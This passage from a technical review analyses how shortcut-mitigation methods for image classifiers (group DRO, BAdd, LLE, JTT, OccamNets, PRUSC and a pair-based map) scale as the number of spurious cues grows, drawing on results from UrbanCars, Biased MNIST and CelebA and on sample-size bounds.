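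The method needs some bias-conflicting images in the training set. If every urban car had an urban background and every country car a country one, no cross-class pair could share a background, and the most similar pairs would be alike for other reasons. On BFFHQ, a set of faces to be classified by age, the method's worst-group accuracy with a linear classifier is 95.87% when 5% of the training images are bias-conflicting and 84.00% when 0.5% are. PRISM gets 92.80% and 83.20%, so the method's lead shrinks from about 3 percentage points to 0.8.

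UrbanCars is the only one of the four benchmarks with two shortcuts, and the gain there depends heavily on the pretrained model. Mertia and colleagues repeated the experiment with SigLIP, another model trained on images and captions, and DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. Each row comes from a single run with a linear classifier.

| Frozen model | Hardest group, no correction | Hardest group, pair-based map |
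|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.71 | 83.87 |
| SigLIP | 62.90 | 87.10 |
| DINOv3 | 80.65 | 83.87 |

With DINOv3, the map helps the classifier get two more images right out of 62. An uncorrected classifier on DINOv3's features does about as well as a corrected one on CLIP's, so a developer who can choose the pretrained model could get most of the benefit by switching from CLIP to DINOv3.

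## What happens when there are more than two shortcuts?

UrbanCars has only ten training images per class in which neither cue matches the class, and a third shortcut would leave almost none. If $K$ cues each match the class in 95% of images, independently of one another, the expected number of images in a class of 4,000 in which no cue matches is $4000\times0.05^K$, which is 10 for two cues and 0.5 for three. With two classes and $K$ two-valued cues, the number of groups also grows, as $2^{K+1}$.

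| Shortcuts ($K$) | Intersection groups | Images per class with every cue uncommon | Photographs to search for 50 such images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 400,000 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.000003 | 64 billion |

With three cues, there is a 61% chance that a class contains no image in which all three mislead. How much this matters depends on what a method requires for each cue or combination of cues.

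| Method | What it needs | $K=3$ | $K=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| subsampling, upweighting, group DRO | labelled groups | 16 | 256 |
| domain-independent training | last layers | 8 | 128 |
| Kim and colleagues' gradient balancing | groups defined by agreement | 8 | 128 |
| BAdd, GMBM | attribute vectors or encoders | 3 | 7 |
| last-layer ensemble (LLE) | last layers | 4 | 8 |
| DIM | directions per class, if the cues' effects add | 3 | 7 |
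| JTT, EIIL | reference models | 1 | 1 |
| Mertia and colleagues' pair-based map | matrices | 1 | 1 |

A method with few parts may still not work with many cues. The additive model from earlier sections, in which the car body contributes 2 to the score and each cue adds or subtracts 2.94, helps show where each kind of method would have problems.

### Balancing groups that may be empty

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so a single empty group leaves no training data. Balancing only the non-empty groups avoids this but leaves some correlation between the cues and the class. For example, three cues and two classes give 16 groups. If neither class has an image in which all three cues are uncommon for that class, balancing the other 14 groups leaves each cue matching the class in four of every seven images, rather than half.

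Group DRO cannot compute a loss for an empty group. If the group contains one image, upweighting gives that image about 3,430 times the weight of an image with three usual cues, and the network can memorise it. Kim and colleagues' groups ignore the class, but with three cues the rarest group would still have only one image on average.

Domain-independent training has a similar difficulty. With three cues, the head for entirely urban surroundings trains on about 3,430 urban cars and, more often than not, no country cars, so it can't learn to tell the two apart. Six of the eight heads train on both classes, but each has about 180 cars of one class and nine or ten of the other.

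### Supplying the cues one by one

BAdd depends much less on the rarest images. In the earlier calculation of each image's influence on the feature extractor at the start of training, images with three misleading cues account for under 1% of the total at $K=3$, while images with one or two account for 98%. If the cues' effects add, BAdd can learn each effect from common combinations and apply it to a combination that never occurs.

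However, the total influence falls steeply. For a class of 4,000 images, it is 380 with one cue, 210 with two, 55 with three and 1.5 with seven. Seven strong, independent cues together identify the class almost perfectly, so once BAdd supplies them, there is little training signal for the extractor to learn from the image. Nearly all of the remaining influence comes from about 15 images in which three or four cues mislead. Larger training steps could make up for weak gradients, but not for having so few informative images. GMBM and MAVias should have the same limit.

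Methods that use text to correct CLIP's vectors avoid empty groups, because a language model can describe a combination of cues that no photograph shows. PRISM would need only 256 descriptions for seven two-valued cues. But PRISM-mini removes more directions as the list of attributes grows, and removing each one can only reduce the class information.

### Editing one cue at a time

Each of LLE's last layers trains on at most one edit, whereas seven cues allow 120 combinations of two or more changes.

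LLE did well on UrbanCars when both cues misled, probably because swapping a cue between two classes reverses its meaning. That advantage disappears with a third cue. When all $K$ cues mislead, the layer trained on swaps of one of them gives the right class a score of

$$2+2.94-2.94\,(K-1).$$

This value is 2 for two cues, -0.94 for three and -3.88 for four. The layer for original images scores even lower, so from three cues onwards every layer favours the wrong class and no weighting of the layers can correct the answer. The calculation treats the features as fixed, but training the extractor on the edited images might make the car body count for more.

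Pooling the edited images to train one classifier still leaves each cue predictive of the class if each copy has only one edit. With one set of originals and an equally large set of swaps for each cue, each cue matches the class in 65% of the pooled images at $K=2$, 72.5% at $K=3$ and 84% at $K=7$. Each cue could instead be swapped independently with probability one half. It would then match the class half the time, however many cues there were, and each image would need at most $K$ edits. But later edits would have to work on already edited images, and the flaws would accumulate.

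### Inferring the cues from errors or similarities

With more shortcuts, the reference model in JTT and EIIL can make almost no errors. In the additive model with seven cues, the reference model misclassifies an image only when at least four cues point to the wrong class, which happens in fewer than one image per class. Stopping its training early would produce more errors, but most of them could come from a single cue, as on UrbanCars.

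Sebra could run out of images as it works through the cues. If each stage removed every image in which one cue has its usual value, 200 images per class would remain after the first stage, ten after the second and usually none after the third. Sebra would then have nothing left to use for ranking images by the car itself.

With $K$ binary cues, DIM might need only one direction per cue, whereas a clustering method such as Domino might need a cluster for each of a class's $2^K$ subgroups. But DIM can't measure accuracy on a subgroup that is missing from its held-out images.

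Similar pairs of images are more plentiful than images with rare combinations. Among the 16 million cross-class pairs in a dataset the size of UrbanCars, about 13,700 would share all three cues. Three quarters of those pairs include no image with three uncommon cues. A typical pair might be a sedan with one uncommon cue and a van with the other two. With seven cues, only about one pair would share them all, but about 320,000 would share exactly three. The pair-based map could therefore still find examples of every cue, if similarity in the pretrained features reflects them all. Mertia and colleagues tested it with at most two cues.

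### Biased MNIST

The most direct experiments with many cues use Biased MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset on which Li, Vo and Nakayama tested Partition-and-Debias. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan introduced it in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2022) because earlier studies tested too few kinds of bias and sometimes tuned their methods on the test set. Their version has seven cues with ten values each, and each cue has a 70% correlation with the digit. Combining the ten digits with every set of cue values gives 100 million possible intersection groups.

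Shrestha and colleagues kept all seven cues in the images and varied how many of them the methods had labels for, from one to seven. They concluded that every method that used the labels was less accurate than standard training. In their detailed results, however, upweighting slightly outperformed standard training's 42.0% accuracy, reaching 43.2% with labels for six cues and 44.0% with labels for all seven.

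*OccamNets* (2022) uses a harder version with six cues, leaving out the digit's position, and raises the correlation to 95%. The training set has 50,000 images. If the cues vary independently and their uncommon values are equally frequent, about 36,800 images have the usual value for all six cues. Another 11,600 have one uncommon value and fall into 540 groups of about 21. Most of the remaining 1,600 or so are the only image in their group.

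Group DRO reached only 19.2% accuracy here, against 36.8% for standard training, even though it had the true label of every cue. This is probably because it shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss, which often contains only one image. Upweighting reached 37.7%. Predictive Group Invariance (PGI), which makes the predictions for easy and hard images of the same class more alike, reached 48.6%.

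### A network with early exits

*OccamNets* proposes a change to the network's architecture that needs no shortcut labels for training. It adds a classifier, called an exit, after each block of a ResNet-18. Each exit scores the classes at every location in the image and averages the scores into a prediction, and a small gate beside it estimates the probability that the prediction is right. At test time, the network uses the prediction from the earliest exit whose gate gives a probability of at least 0.5 and stops there. This excludes the very first exit, which only helps to weight the training images.

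A further loss discourages the network from using the whole picture. Let $c^l$ be the class probabilities at location $l$, $c_y^l$ the probability of the right class there, and $\bar c_y$ its average over all locations. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CS}}=\sum_l \mathbb 1\big(c_y^l<\bar c_y\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(c^l,\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of classes. Wherever the evidence for the right class is below average, the loss pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. This should help to exclude a letter that stands beside the digit.

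The table gives accuracy on test images in which the cues are no longer correlated with the digit. Each gap is the accuracy when one cue has an uncommon value minus the accuracy when it has its usual value.

| Method | Accuracy | Digit size | Digit colour | Texture type | Texture colour | Letter | Letter colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard training | 36.8 | -55.9 | -46.4 | -43.7 | -5.6 | -11.0 | -9.8 |
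| PGI, with labels | 48.6 | -48.1 | -40.2 | -34.4 | -3.0 | -20.7 | -7.9 |
| early exits | 65.0 | -32.9 | -34.8 | -18.5 | -2.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| early exits and PGI | 69.6 | -28.7 | -30.5 | -21.2 | -2.0 | 0.0 | -1.0 |

PGI narrows five gaps but nearly doubles the one for the letter. That gap widens because accuracy rises more when the letter is usual for the digit (from 46.7% to 67.2%) than when it is uncommon (from 35.7% to 46.5%). The usual letter may have more effect once digit size, colour and texture no longer dominate the result.

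Early exits narrow every gap relative to standard training and almost eliminate the two gaps for the letter. Gaps of more than 30 points remain for the digit's size and colour. These are properties of the digit itself, so they are still available as shortcuts even if the network uses only the part of the image containing the digit.

The ablations support both parts of the design. Accuracy is 35.9% with a single exit at the end and 48.2% without the loss on irrelevant locations. But giving difficult images extra weight at later exits does not help on this dataset, since accuracy is 66.3% with equal weights.

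Digits may suit the method unusually well. Almost 60% of the test images leave at the earliest exit, so the network rarely needs its full depth. On BAR's action photographs, early exits raise accuracy only from 51.3% to 52.6%, which is within the variation between training runs. The settings for Biased MNIST were also chosen using an unbiased validation set, and building one requires knowing the cues.

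Results on this benchmark are hard to compare across papers. Li, Vo and Nakayama reported 53.9% for standard training with seven cues at 95%, well above the 36.8% here with six, so their 70.4% for Partition-and-Debias doesn't show that it beats early exits. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports accuracies of 90.4% to 95.8% on BiasedMNIST, a different benchmark with a similar name, where colour is the only cue.

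### Seven attributes in CelebA, tested separately

Photographs of people naturally contain many correlated attributes. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) tested seven of them in CelebA, with blond hair as the class. Their method, PRUSC, searches a trained network for a smaller network that relies less on shortcuts. It uses no shortcut labels, even for validation.

PRUSC first sorts the training images into eight clusters by their feature vectors, on the assumption that images with the same spurious attribute lie close together. It builds a class-balanced subset from these clusters, including images that lie in a cluster dominated by another class. It then freezes the network's weights and learns which of them to keep by minimising

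$$L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_i\pi_i+\beta L_{\text{con}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss and $\pi_i$ controls the probability of keeping weight $i$, so the middle term favours a small network. The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images in the same cluster. After removing about half the weights, PRUSC briefly fine-tunes the rest on the balanced subset.

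For each attribute, the table shows the group on which standard training does worst. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had labels for gender only.

| Attribute | Group | Standard training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | PRUSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender | blond men | 50.2 | 88.8 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| beard | blond, with a beard | 37.5 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 92.2 |
| heavy makeup | not blond, with makeup | 79.6 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 92.7 |
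| lipstick | not blond, with lipstick | 79.4 | 89.9 | 82.6 | 92.2 |
| age | not blond, young | 87.5 | 91.3 | 85.4 | 92.8 |
| pale skin | not blond, pale | 83.5 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 88.7 |
| nose size | not blond, no big nose | 85.8 | 89.2 | 82.8 | 90.4 |

PRUSC has the best result in every row, although the test set contains only 64 blond people with beards. Group DRO also improves every row, even though it has labels for only one attribute. Le and colleagues attribute this to correlations between attributes, and beards, makeup and lipstick are closely tied to gender in CelebA. The seven attributes are therefore far from seven independent shortcuts, and a developer may not need labels for all of them.

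The table leaves out older people who are not blond. Standard training classifies 90.9% of them correctly, but PRUSC gets only 81.4%, group DRO 84.5% and last-layer retraining 79.1%. The test set has more than 6,000 such people, so the drop isn't chance. Most older people in CelebA are men, and a classifier that associates men with dark hair gets many of them right even if their hair is grey. Removing the gender cue would make it misclassify more of them. The drop under all three methods fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

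Le and colleagues split the images by one attribute at a time, which gives 28 overlapping groups instead of 256 intersection groups. They therefore don't test the seven shortcuts jointly, and their figures don't show what happens when several attributes are uncommon at once. The tests on MultiCelebA do show this, for up to four attributes. Some of the 256 groups, such as bearded people wearing lipstick, would be nearly empty in any collection of portraits.

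The number of clusters may need to grow with the number of attributes. When gender was the only attribute scored, PRUSC was unstable with fewer than eight clusters and fairly stable above that. If each combination of independent attributes formed its own cluster, the number of clusters would double with every new attribute. Correlated attributes, like those in CelebA, should need fewer.

### How many images does a guarantee require?

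Learning theory can say how many images each group needs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a developer can measure a fixed classifier's accuracy in all of $G$ groups to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, by using

$$n=\frac{\ln(2G/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random images from each group. For an error of five points and a probability of 95%, this is about 1,290 images per group with 16 groups and 2,260 with 2,048 groups. The number per group grows only slowly. Choosing among many possible classifiers, as training does, requires more.

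Obtaining the images is the harder part. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) is part of a line of theory that assumes a learner can draw examples from each of $k$ distributions as needed. If each distribution is an intersection group, the learner can request more images of a rare group as easily as of a common one, but a developer with a fixed collection of photographs can't. With three cues at 95%, finding 1,290 urban cars with every cue uncommon would require searching about ten million pictures of urban cars.

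Larger, overlapping groups need far fewer images, because each image counts towards many of them. Ten two-valued cues give 40 groups defined by the class and a single cue. The smallest contains 5% of its class, so the bound requires about 29,500 images per class. Groups defined by the class and a pair of cues, which would also reveal an XOR shortcut, would need about 766,000.

*Multicalibration* requires a classifier's probabilities to be right on average within every group in a large family of groups, which can overlap freely. If the classifier gives some images in a group an 80% probability of "urban", about 80% of those images should be urban. Each group must contain enough images to check this.

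Even with unlimited data, multicalibration does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. Its groups depend on what the image shows, not on the true class. On UrbanCars, 3,610 of the 3,620 training images with an urban background and an urban object show urban cars. A classifier that ignores the car and gives each of these images a 99.7% probability of showing an urban car is calibrated in this group. If it also uses the share of urban cars in each of the other three combinations as its probability there, it is calibrated in every group defined by background and object. Yet it misclassifies every car whose background and object are both typical of the other class. Groups defined by the type of car would reveal this problem, but only if someone included them.

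If a group has no training images, two classifiers that agree on every other group have the same training loss, however differently they treat the missing one. Choosing between them requires an assumption, such as BAdd's implicit assumption that the cues' effects are additive.
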